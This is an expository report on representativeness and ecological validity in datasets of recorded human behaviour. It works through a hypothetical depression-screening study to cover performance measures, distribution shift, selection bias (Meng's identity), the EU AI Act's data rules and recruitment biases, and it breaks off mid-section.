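# Representativeness and ecological validity in datasets of human behaviour, and the models trained on them

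## Recordings of behaviour, the models trained on them, and what validity means

A behavioural recording is video, audio, a transcript or sensor data of what people did. Researchers use such recordings to train and test models that recognise emotion, screen for depression, detect lies or time a machine's replies in conversation. A model learns from recordings of particular people in particular situations to predict labels, which are values attached to those recordings. Its users then apply it to other people in other situations. How well it works there depends largely on the dataset's representativeness and ecological validity. Representativeness is how well a dataset matches a stated target population in the respects that matter for a stated use. The target population is the people and situations that a claim about the model covers. Ecological validity, in current usage, is how far behaviour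 recorded in a study resembles behaviour in the situation of use.

### Four kinds of recording

Face video is the most familiar kind of recording. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit that takes images or video of a face and returns the positions of facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, the direction of gaze, the action units (small muscle movements such as raising a brow) and one of eight emotions. One network places the landmarks, a second turns the image into general features, and separate output layers use both to compute gaze, action units and emotion. The labels used to train these layers came from different datasets. The emotion labels came from AffectNet, a collection of about a million images, and the action-unit labels from two video collections, DISFA and BP4D. Someone who wants to use the toolkit with elderly patients, for example,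 therefore has to check separately whether each output suits them.

Labelling an emotion also takes more interpretation than labelling an action unit. Renier, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *Nonverbal Social Sensing*, distinguish movement units, which human coders can record fairly objectively, from inferences such as friendliness or hireability, which depend on context.

Speech emotion models usually start from an encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. As *TTS-CtrlNet* (2025) describes the method, the encoder processes a whole utterance, the model averages the resulting features into one fixed-length vector, and an output layer learns to predict the emotion label from that vector. The labels usually combine the judgements of several annotators. In MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast clips, at least five people judged each clip, and *Developing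 a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) notes that the test set leaves out clips where they did not agree on one emotion. A test score on MSP-Podcast therefore measures performance only on speech whose emotion listeners could agree on.

Conversation models work on the timing between speakers. Voice activity projection takes the last 30 seconds of a dialogue and predicts, about ten times a second, who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The version in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) takes one audio channel per speaker and returns two numbers, one for the next 600 milliseconds and one for the rest of the two seconds. The next two seconds of the recording serve as the label, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Human judgement enters afterwards, when developers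 decide which future patterns count as an event such as a change of speaker or a backchannel (a brief "mm-hm" from the listener). They then predict the event by adding up the probabilities of those patterns, as *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation* (2026) explains.

Phones and watches record behaviour more coarsely and for much longer. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Apple on 27 measures such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate. Each input covers one person's week in 168 hourly rows, with 27 columns of values and 27 that mark which values are missing. The model compresses the week into a single vector, which the team uses to predict health states such as pregnancy or a history of smoking. The labels for these states come from surveys and medical records. The 161,855 participants were adult volunteers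 in the United States who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch, and Erturk and colleagues warn that the sample has too few women, older adults and ethnic minorities. Within a single dataset, different measures can also cover different participants. The training part of *OpenMHC* (2026), another phone-and-watch dataset, has 3,437 participants with phone step counts, 1,052 with sleep data and 236 with strength training.

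### From a person to a score

Researchers make many decisions in turning a person's behaviour into a published number. Suppose a team wants to screen for depression from video interviews. Ana, who is 34, sees its poster in a hospital waiting room and signs up. The team's first decisions were where to hang the poster and whom to exclude, in this case people who take sedatives.

Ana sits in a quiet room and answers an interviewer's fixed questions for fifteen minutes. The team chose this situation over a phone call with her sister or a meeting at work, where she might talk differently. A webcam at eye level and a clip-on microphone record her. The team discards any recordings with poor light, a decision that is part of choosing the sensors.

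Ana's team must then label her as depressed or not depressed. Depression is a construct, something a label is supposed to measure but nobody can observe directly. Renier and colleagues list several sources of labels, including self-reports, experts, trained coders and untrained raters. Ana's team uses a questionnaire about the past two weeks and counts a score of 10 or more as "depressed". Ana scores 12, so she is labelled depressed, while someone who scored 9 would not be.

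For training, the team cuts each interview into ten-second clips and gives every clip its speaker's label, so even the clip of Ana laughing at a joke is labelled depressed. The model trains directly on the video rather than on extracted smiles, pauses and nods, so the team won't know which cues it uses. The team divides the data by person, and all ninety of Ana's clips go into the test set.

To test the model, the team averages its outputs over each person's clips, applies a threshold to the average and compares the result with the person's label. Ana's fifteen minutes now count as one right or wrong answer among 200. The team chooses accuracy as its measure and reports 85%.

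In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) describe the same sequence in general terms: goal, data, model, evaluation and published claim. They find sources of error at every stage. Most of the text in machine-learning papers tends to be about the model.

### Measures of performance

Suppose 40 of the 200 people in Ana's test set are labelled "depressed". The model flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly. It misses 10 and raises 20 false alarms, which leaves 140 people correctly unflagged. The table compares this model with an empty model that answers "not depressed" every time.

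| Measure | How to compute it | Ana's team's model | Empty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that match the label | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | Share correct within each class, averaged over the classes | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| F1 for "depressed" | Twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus misses plus false alarms | 0.67 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | F1 for each class in turn, averaged | 0.78 | 0.44 |
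| Kappa | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.57 | 0 |

When one class is much more common than the other, a model that always predicts the common class can have high accuracy, so papers with lopsided classes should report another measure as well. Kappa is mostly used to measure agreement between annotators. Suppose two people label the same videos and agree on 85% of them. If one labels 25% of the videos "depressed" and the other labels 20%, they would be expected to agree on 65% by chance. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance (20 percentage points) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (35 points), which gives about 0.57.

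AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. The standard measure for transcripts is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If Ana says "I have not slept well" and the software returns "I have slept well", the word error rate is one in five, or 20%, even though the meaning is reversed.

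Some of these numbers depend on the proportion of people who are depressed, even when the model performs equally well on each group. In the test set, one person in five was depressed, and 60% of the people flagged had the label. Among 4,000 people of whom one in twenty is depressed, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would give 150 correct flags and 475 false ones, so only 24% of those flagged would have the label. AUROC and balanced accuracy would not change.

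### Error in the dataset and error in use

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what a test score estimates. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a recording, $y$ its label and $\ell$ a loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test error is an average over $n$ test cases:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

For Ana's team that is 0.15. It estimates the expected error under the distribution $P_D$ from which the dataset came:

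$$R_D(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_D}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this step. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. (Ninety clips of one woman are not ninety independent draws, which is a good reason to count Ana once.) A user needs a different quantity, the expected error under the distribution of use:

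$$R_U(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_U}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

More recordings of the same kind bring $\hat R$ closer to $R_D$, but not to $R_U$. The same gap applies to F1 and AUROC, although they are not simple averages over cases.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the gap into two parts by changing one thing at a time. They first replace the dataset's inputs with those of the new setting while the relation between input and label stays as it was, and then replace that relation too. For recordings of people a finer split along the same lines is more useful. Let $g$ be the person, including whether that person is depressed, and $s$ the situation together with what the person does in it. The probability of a labelled recording is then a product of four factors:

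$$P(g,s,x,y)=P(g)\,P(s\mid g)\,P(x\mid g,s)\,P(y\mid g,s,x)$$

Write $R_{UDDD}$ for the expected error when the first factor comes from use and the other three from the dataset, and so on. The gap becomes

$$R_U-R_D=\underbrace{R_{UDDD}-R_{DDDD}}_{\text{people}}+\underbrace{R_{UUDD}-R_{UDDD}}_{\text{situations}}+\underbrace{R_{UUUD}-R_{UUDD}}_{\text{recording conditions}}+\underbrace{R_{UUUU}-R_{UUUD}}_{\text{labels}}$$

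Suppose a delivery firm puts the model into an app for its drivers. In this made-up example, the error rises from 0.15 to 0.18 because the people are different, and then to 0.25 because they talk to a phone in the kitchen with no interviewer present. It falls to 0.24 because the phone has a better microphone, then rises to 0.30 because the firm cares about a clinician's diagnosis, whereas the team used a questionnaire. A part of the total change in error can therefore be negative, and a team that tested only on new microphones would have seen the error fall and been reassured.

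Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a similar list for medical scans. In this report's terms, differences in patient populations and in how common the disease is fall under people, differences between scanners under recording conditions, and differences in annotation policy under labels. They also list differences in how a disease appears in the body. They do not include the situation, which matters much less for a prostate scan than for a recorded conversation.

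The parts of the split depend on the order of the swaps. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) therefore averages over all possible orders, which requires assuming that we know which variables cause which. The paper shows why this assumption is needed with a model $f(x)=\phi x$ under squared error. In one case the label causes the input, and the average label moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. In the other the input causes the label, and the average input moves by the same amount. The error changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$ in both cases, so we can't infer the cause from the size of the drop. To find the direction, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the recording would have changed the label. Editing could have changed the label "sad" from an annotator who watched Ana, but not her questionnaire score of 12.

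The direction has practical consequences. If depression is rarer among the drivers, a slow, flat voice is weaker evidence of depression, so the relation between input and label changes even though the questionnaire is the same. This would count as a change in labels under the two-part split, but it counts as a change in people under the four-part split, because $g$ includes the person's condition.

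If the dataset contains nobody like the drivers, the mixed terms have no definite value, because no data show how such people would have behaved in the interview room. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a separate term for cases that were rare or absent in training. All these methods also need labelled recordings from the setting of use, which a team seldom has before launch. Until then, the four parts work better as a checklist than as a calculation. Even with $P_U$ written down, somebody still has to argue that future use will follow it (*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2026).

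### Validity, reproduction and replication

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. If Ana has a newborn, she may score 12 because she is exhausted, and a model that predicts her score perfectly would then be predicting her tiredness rather than the intended construct.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) defines internal validity as the extent to which an experiment can establish with confidence that one variable affects another. If the team had recorded its depressed participants in the hospital and the others in a university office, a high test score would be poor evidence that depression changes how people talk, because the difference in rooms could also explain the score.

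External validity is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the conditions of the study. Campbell and Stanley's 1963 definition, quoted in *External Validity* (2015), covers generalization across populations, settings, treatments and measurements. The delivery drivers are a test of external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, for each kind of validity, that having it does not guarantee the others. A sound measure does not establish a cause, and a sound causal finding may not hold for anyone outside the study.

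Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so calling a dataset valid is incomplete without saying which conclusion it supports. Ana's team may be justified in concluding that its model would do about as well on more volunteers from the same waiting room. Each further conclusion needs additional assumptions and evidence for them, whether it is that the model would do well on another team's interviews, that it detects depression in general, or that a clinic should act on its output.

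Reproduction means obtaining the same result from the same data, as when a second team runs the code on the same 200 people and gets 85% again. Replication means testing the same claim on newly collected data, so the second team hangs its own posters and records new people. The distinction matters here because of psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to replicate. Usage varies between fields. Hullman and colleagues, writing about machine learning, use "replication" for re-implementing a method from its description, which may involve no new data. Image recognition provides an example of replication with new data. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet photograph benchmark in 2019 by following its original collection procedure and tested existing models on the new pictures.

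## Defining whom and what the recordings should represent

Recht's group could rebuild ImageNet because the original collectors had described their procedure. Before describing its procedure, a team that records people has to write down which people and situations the recordings should represent. Many teams just call their data "representative" or "ecologically valid", but both terms have several meanings, and the same recordings can satisfy one meaning without satisfying another.

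### What "representative" can mean

In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could study a part of the population instead of counting everyone. Some members thought the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount that Kiaer wanted an "approximate miniature" of the country, with industries and regions in their true proportions. Matching the population's proportions is still a common meaning of "representative", but nobody can check the match on every variable. A sample with the right ages and occupations may still contain too many talkative people, which matters a good deal in a study of conversation.

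In 1934 Jerzy Neyman used "representative" to describe the sampling method, regardless of what the sample looked like. If each person has a known chance of selection, a statistician can weight the answers and get sound estimates even from a lopsided sample. Most datasets of behaviour come from volunteers, and nobody knows each volunteer's chance of being included.

A dataset can instead aim for coverage, which means having enough people from every group that matters, whatever the group's share of the population. Chasalow and Levy cite Raji and Buolamwini, who use "user-representative" for test sets that include equal numbers from each subgroup of users, deliberately departing from the subgroups' actual proportions.

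"Representative" can also mean typical. Helen and Robert Lynd wrote in *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, that they had looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also admitted that its small Black and foreign-born population was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results. Chasalow and Levy use the case to show that a "typical" example often reflects somebody's ideal. A team that picks clips of "typical" anger for its annotators could likewise end up with somebody's ideal of anger.

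Machine-learning researchers sometimes call data "representative" when it is varied enough for a model to learn patterns that apply to new cases. It is easy to overstate how widely those patterns apply, since a random test split represents only the dataset it came from. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely be used without further explanation.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, examined how 108 papers with new datasets at one 2021 machine-learning conference used the idea of representativeness. They found coverage in 61% of the papers and proportional match in 14%, while 9% claimed representativeness without justification. In 32 papers from a computer-vision conference, coverage appeared in 84%. Readers who take "representative" in a dataset paper to mean proportional will therefore often be wrong.

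### A sample that covers a population without matching it

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also tested how the choice affects a model. They used census records of 195,665 working Californians to predict income from nine facts, such as age, education and hours worked. They held out a fifth of the records for testing and drew training samples of 31,306 people from the rest. The proportional sample matched the population's shares of 54 combinations of age, sex and race. For the coverage sample, they gave people a higher chance of selection if few others in the data resembled them.

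They measured coverage by entropy. If $s_k$ is the share of the sample in group $k$, then

$$C=-\sum_k s_k\log s_k$$

which is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups are equally large. To measure the match they used the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, one would have to shift people's values to turn the sample's distribution into the population's.

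| | Proportional sample | Coverage sample |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of race (higher means better coverage) | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Distance from the population in hours worked (lower means a better match) | 0.07 | 3.71 |
| Squared error on other Californians, in log income | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| Disparity in predictions between White and Native American people | 0.240 | 0.164 |

The coverage sample represents the range of the data better but its proportions much worse. The model trained on it did worse on Californians as a whole, because most of them belong to the crowded parts of the data, which the coverage sample had sampled thinly. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied both models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model was better in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. Matching proportions therefore seems better when the place of use is known and resembles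 the source of the data, and sampling for coverage seems better when the model will be used elsewhere. These were linear models with nine inputs, though, and a network trained on video could behave differently. Sampling for coverage also helps only groups that differ from others in the measured features.

The trade-off is easier to calculate for a test set. Suppose the delivery firm from the previous section has 4,000 drivers, of whom 90% are men, and one in twenty drivers of each sex is depressed. A proportional sample of 200 would contain 9 depressed men and 1 depressed woman. The hit rate for women would be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model detects that one woman's depression.

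Alternatively the team records 50 people in each of four groups: depressed men, depressed women, other men and other women. It can now estimate women's hit rate from 50 people. Half of this sample is depressed, however, so its plain accuracy doesn't apply to the firm. If the model is right about 75% of depressed people and 87.5% of the others, accuracy in the sample is about 81%. Weighting the groups by their real shares gives

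$$0.05\times0.75+0.95\times0.875\approx0.87$$

The team can recover the firm's figure from the balanced sample by weighting the results, because it knows each group's share of the firm. But no weighting can recover the hit rate for women from a sample with only one depressed woman. For testing, it is usually better to sample for coverage and then apply weights. The drawback here is that the firm employs only about 20 depressed women, so the team would have to find the other 30 elsewhere.

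### Ecological validity, then and now

Both samples so far concern people. A dataset also samples situations, and the term for that has drifted a long way from its origin. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace it to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced "ecological validity" around 1949 as the name of a correlation. People cannot perceive the size of a distant object directly. They have cues, such as the size of its image on the retina, which are only loosely related to it. The ecological validity of a cue $c$ for a property $d$ is the correlation between them in a given environment:

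$$\text{ecological validity of } c=\mathrm{corr}(c,d)$$

Brunswik's ecological validity, the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, can be high in one environment and low in another. For example, long pauses might correlate at 0.4 with depression among people interviewed in a quiet room, but only at 0.1 among drivers who have just finished a night shift, because nearly all of them pause a lot. A model trained on the interviews would put too much weight on pauses when predicting depression in the drivers.

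Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for his method of making results generalize. It requires researchers to sample situations and tasks from a target ecology (the range of circumstances they care about), just as they sample people from a target population. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) gives the underlying rule that one may generalize only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. Ana's team recorded 200 people in the same room with the same list of questions, so it has sampled only one situation and, by this rule, cannot generalize to others.

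Later psychologists treated the two ideas as one. In 1976 Ulric Neisser used ecological validity as a reminder that an experiment's artificial situation may differ from the everyday world. Textbooks came to define it as resemblance to the real world, and Holleman and colleagues found writers applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and theories. Urie Bronfenbrenner defined it more carefully in 1977, calling a study ecologically valid to the extent that the environment its participants experience has the properties the investigator assumes it has. By this definition, an unfamiliar laboratory room is a good place to study how children react to unfamiliar places but a poor place to study how they behave at home.

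### Why "real world" is not a specification

Holleman and colleagues object that researchers who call for more ecological validity rarely say what an experiment should resemble. Some scholars have proposed rating a study's stimuli, task and setting by how natural and how complex they are, but nobody has defined either scale. In 1899 Wesley Mills complained that cats shut in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming a concrete fault in them. Complexity is just as hard to define, because a live face may be more complex than a photograph for the scientist who has to explain the viewer's behaviour, but no harder for the viewer to look at.

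The term "real world" has the same defect, because it has no stated properties to compare a study with. Holleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people baked a cake while wearing eye trackers and seldom looked at their partners. After comparing this result with other studies, the experimenters said they could not generalize about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that no such category of behaviour exists. Baking with someone, sharing a meal and sitting in a waiting room make different demands on the eyes, and none of these situations is more real than the others.

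Holleman and colleagues propose that researchers study attention in specific contexts, such as baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, describe the task and the people present, and then work out which findings hold across contexts. This could leave an endless list of contexts, since any two kitchens also differ. They accept that psychology needs a theory of which features of an environment matter, but they don't supply one.

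Defining what recordings should represent is easier for people who build models than for psychologists, because they can observe the setting where the model will be used. They can note who else is present, what the person is trying to do, who will see the result and what depends on it. The description "recorded in the wild" gives none of this information. A video blog and a quarrel at home both take place outside the laboratory, but only the blogger is talking to an audience.

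### When a study need not represent anyone

Some studies have good reasons not to define a target population or setting. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, that critics who fault an experiment for its unusual sample or artificial setting often assume the experimenter meant to generalize in a way they never intended. An experiment can test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does elsewhere.

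Suppose an experimenter tests the theory that lack of sleep lengthens the pauses in everyone's speech by keeping twenty students awake for a night and letting twenty others sleep. If careful measurement shows no difference in their pauses, that is evidence against the theory. The students may all come from one rich Western country and aren't a representative sample of any population, but the result still counts because the theory applies to everyone, including them.

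Epidemiologists have had a similar argument. Chasalow and Levy quote one who thought representativeness necessary for opinion polls and public-health work but "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". Others replied that describing a population accurately is also science.

Mook's defence covers a machine-learning paper that claims only that a signal exists, for example that recordings of these 200 people contain information about their questionnaire scores. The paper still has to rule out the possibility that the model recognized the room. The defence fails when someone offers the accuracy as a forecast for other people. "The model is right about 85% of drivers" is a claim about an average over drivers. A mechanism can be real and still be too weak among tired drivers to be useful, and the firm can't work out how many false alarms to expect from a demonstration that depression *can*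 slow speech. The defence often fails well before deployment, when an abstract reports "85% accuracy in detecting depression" without naming a population.

### How much a small selection bias costs

Since such claims are about averages, it helps to know how wrong an average can be when people select themselves into a dataset. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact answer. Take a population of $N$ people, each with an outcome $Y$. Let $R$ be 1 for the $n$ people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let $f=n/N$. The dataset's mean is the population average of $RY$ divided by the population average of $R$, which is $f$. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$:

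$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable like $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing by $f$ gives Meng's identity:

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho_{R,Y}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y$$

The error equals the correlation between inclusion and outcome, multiplied by a factor for the share of the population that is missing and by the spread of the outcome. This follows from algebra, without any assumption about how people got into the data.

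Say that a city has 1,000,000 adults, half of whom have some trait, so that $\sigma_Y=0.5$. An app collects data from 100,000 of them, and the correlation between having the trait and using the app is 0.05. The error is

$$0.05\times\sqrt{\frac{900{,}000}{100{,}000}}\times0.5=0.05\times3\times0.5=0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points. The app would show 57.5% with the trait when the truth is 50%. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, and the behaviour behind it is unremarkable too: 11.5% of people with the trait use the app, against 8.5% of people without it.

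*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) defines the effective sample size of a dataset as the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error. A random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of about $0.5/\sqrt m$, which equals the app's error of 0.075 when $m\approx44$. The app's 100,000 users therefore give about the same accuracy as 44 people drawn at random, at least for estimating this one average.

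They also appear more precise than they are. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.3 points and be wrong by 7.5. In a real random sample, the correlation $\rho$ is never exactly zero, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, which cancels the effect of a large population. Nothing guarantees this with volunteers. Their error is about $\rho\sqrt N$ times the standard error of a random sample, or 50 times here.

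Meng's own example was the 2016 US presidential election, for which large surveys covered about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, which made those 2.3 million answers about as informative as 400 from a random sample. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same pattern in a poll of the 2024 election. The poll's estimates of Trump's share were within the usual margins of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by more than ten standard errors in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

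A test error is an average too, so the identity applies to it directly. Let $Y$ be 1 when the model is wrong about a person. Suppose it would be wrong about 30% of the 4,000 drivers, and that 200 volunteer for the test. If drivers whom the model misjudges are slightly less willing to volunteer, with a correlation of −0.05, the error comes to

$$-0.05\times\sqrt{\frac{3{,}800}{200}}\times0.458\approx-0.10$$

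and the test reports 20% wrong instead of 30%. The people who volunteer might well be the ones who talk freely to a camera, which would make them easier to classify.

Computing the correlation requires the true population average, which is usually what the sample was meant to estimate. *Big data, big problems* (2021), part of a dispute over surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, describes how Bradley and colleagues used official vaccination counts as the true values. No such count exists for depression among drivers. The identity is then most useful for working out how large a correlation would overturn a conclusion, and for the drivers a very small one would be enough.

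Meng's identity also assumes that the recorded values are correct, so errors in labels add to the error it describes. Meng stresses that data quality depends on the purpose, because the correlation is specific to one outcome. The same volunteers might give an excellent estimate of average height and a terrible one of average loneliness. The identity applies to averages, and Meng leaves the harder problem of training a model for later work. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses the identity to explain why adding training data from other sources can fail to help, or even do harm, when the added data suit the purpose poorly.

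### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" systems. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent, and look for biases and gaps.

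The Act does not define "sufficiently representative". Its wording about groups fits coverage of each group better than a proportional match to the population, and its wording about settings comes close to Brunswik's demand that researchers sample situations as well as people. A provider that recorded enough drivers of every kind, but only in a hospital interview room, would struggle to meet the requirement about settings.

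Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. So the delivery firm could not lawfully use a model to find out which drivers are angry with their manager. A depression screener will often count as a medical device, and it is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess it.

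The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. One reason it gives is that the technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

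A team cannot check whether its data cover an ethnic group or people with an illness unless it records people's ethnicity or health, and EU law restricts the use of such information. The amendment also adds Article 4a, which lets providers use this information to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must protect it, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

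### A worked statement

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest that a dataset's creators should use the datasheet that accompanies it to state its purpose, its target population, the kind of representativeness sought and how well the data achieve it. A datasheet for recordings of behaviour also needs a separate entry for the situation. If Ana's team agreed to build the drivers' app, they could write the following before recording anyone.

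| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Use | The app advises a driver to see a doctor. Only the driver sees the result. |
| Target population | Everyone who drives for the firm in the next two years, including part-time and night drivers and people who take sedatives. About 4,000 people, 10% of them women. |
| Situation | At home within three hours of a shift, answering five recorded questions aloud on the driver's own phone, with no interviewer. Other people or a television may be audible. |
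| Construct | A current depressive episode, as a clinician would diagnose it within a week of the recording. |
| Representativeness of the test set | Coverage: 50 people for each combination of sex and diagnosis, with night drivers in all four groups. Overall results weighted to the firm's proportions. |
| Known gap | The firm has only about 20 depressed women, so at least 30 must come from other delivery firms. |
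| Claim | Hit rates and false-alarm rates for men and for women in this situation. No claim about other occupations or about conversations with a doctor. |

Each entry limits what can serve as test data. The team excluded people who take sedatives from its first study, but some of the app's users will take them, so the test must include such people. Ana's interview cannot be test data for this use, because she is not a driver and was talking to an interviewer. It may still be worth keeping for training, where the extra variety could help.

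The population entry covers the next two years, but every recording will come from the past. Chasalow and Levy point out that data stop representing a group when the group changes. If the firm hires 500 students for the summer, or drivers start using the app on their days off, anyone who reads the statement can tell that the test results no longer cover all the app's users.

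## Choosing the people to record

The test set for the drivers' app needs 50 depressed women, and the firm employs only about 20. The team has to find at least 30 more in other firms, and any way of finding them will reach some women more easily than others. A notice in a depot canteen misses drivers who never stop at the depot, and a request through company doctors reaches only women who have already told a doctor that they feel low. Most datasets of behaviour recruit people through one of a few routes, each of which misses some people.

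### Recruitment routes and whom they miss

Students are the easiest people for university researchers to recruit. Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, contacted more than 20,000 students in eight countries. Of these, 13,398 filled in a first questionnaire and 678 then took part in the phone study. Participants had to release their phone data and own a compatible Android phone, which ruled out anyone who had only an iPhone. Recruiting students also leaves out people who never went to university and most people over 30. The age range can be narrower still, as in GLOBEM, a dataset of phone and fitness-tracker recordings from University of Washington undergraduates with a mean age of 19.2 (*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, 2026).

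Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through a website, tend to vary more in age and occupation. But recruiting them misses people without a decent computer or a quiet room, people in countries where the platform does not pay, and people too ill or too busy to do the tasks. Some crowdworkers also take part in so many studies that they learn what researchers usually want.

Recruiting patients through a clinic gives a team access to diagnoses, but it leaves out people who have never seen a doctor about their illness, and often those too ill to take part. The review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* includes one study limited to stable outpatients, one limited to young outpatients with mild illness, and one with only 16 participants.

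Volunteers who answer an advertisement or download an app usually have some interest in its subject. For *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) recruited 5,262 people across the United States through a mood-tracking app. About 69% were women and 60.5% were aged 18 to 25. Volunteers also skip questions, and not always at random. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) note that in some groups a person's mood predicts whether they will answer later prompts. A dataset can therefore lack answers from the days when participants felt worst.

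Public figures are convenient subjects because recordings of them are already online. VoxCeleb, a widely used speech dataset, consists of clips of celebrities talking in YouTube videos. They are used to cameras, and shy people are probably rare among them. An editor may also have cut their hesitations. This matters for any model that infers something about a speaker from hesitation.

### The critique of WEIRD samples

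In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan published *The weirdest people in the world?*, which introduced the now-common term WEIRD for samples drawn from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants, many of them undergraduates, came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population.

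Narrow sampling does harm because people behave differently across populations. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan collected comparisons across populations and found large differences even in visual perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while the illusion hardly affected San foragers in the Kalahari. In several areas, participants from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies were at the extreme end of the range.

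The comparisons were patchy, and the three psychologists accepted that some abilities look much the same everywhere. But they argued that nobody can tell which ones by studying a single population. Models trained on behaviour face an additional difficulty because the same act can have different causes. Meegahapola and colleagues give the example of cycling, which is everyday transport in Aalborg but may be exercise in Ulaanbaatar. A model that learned how cycling relates to mood in Denmark could easily be wrong in Mongolia.

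Recruiting in more countries only partly answers the critique. All 678 people in the eight-country study were at university, so the sample is less Western than usual but just as educated. Two-thirds of the participants and three-quarters of the mood reports came from Italy and Mongolia, so averages over the whole dataset mostly describe students at one university in Trento and one in Mongolia.

### How the mix of people changes a score

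Suppose a model is right about 90% of people in group A and 60% of people in group B. If $p$ is group A's share of the test set, overall accuracy is

$$0.90\,p+0.60\,(1-p)$$

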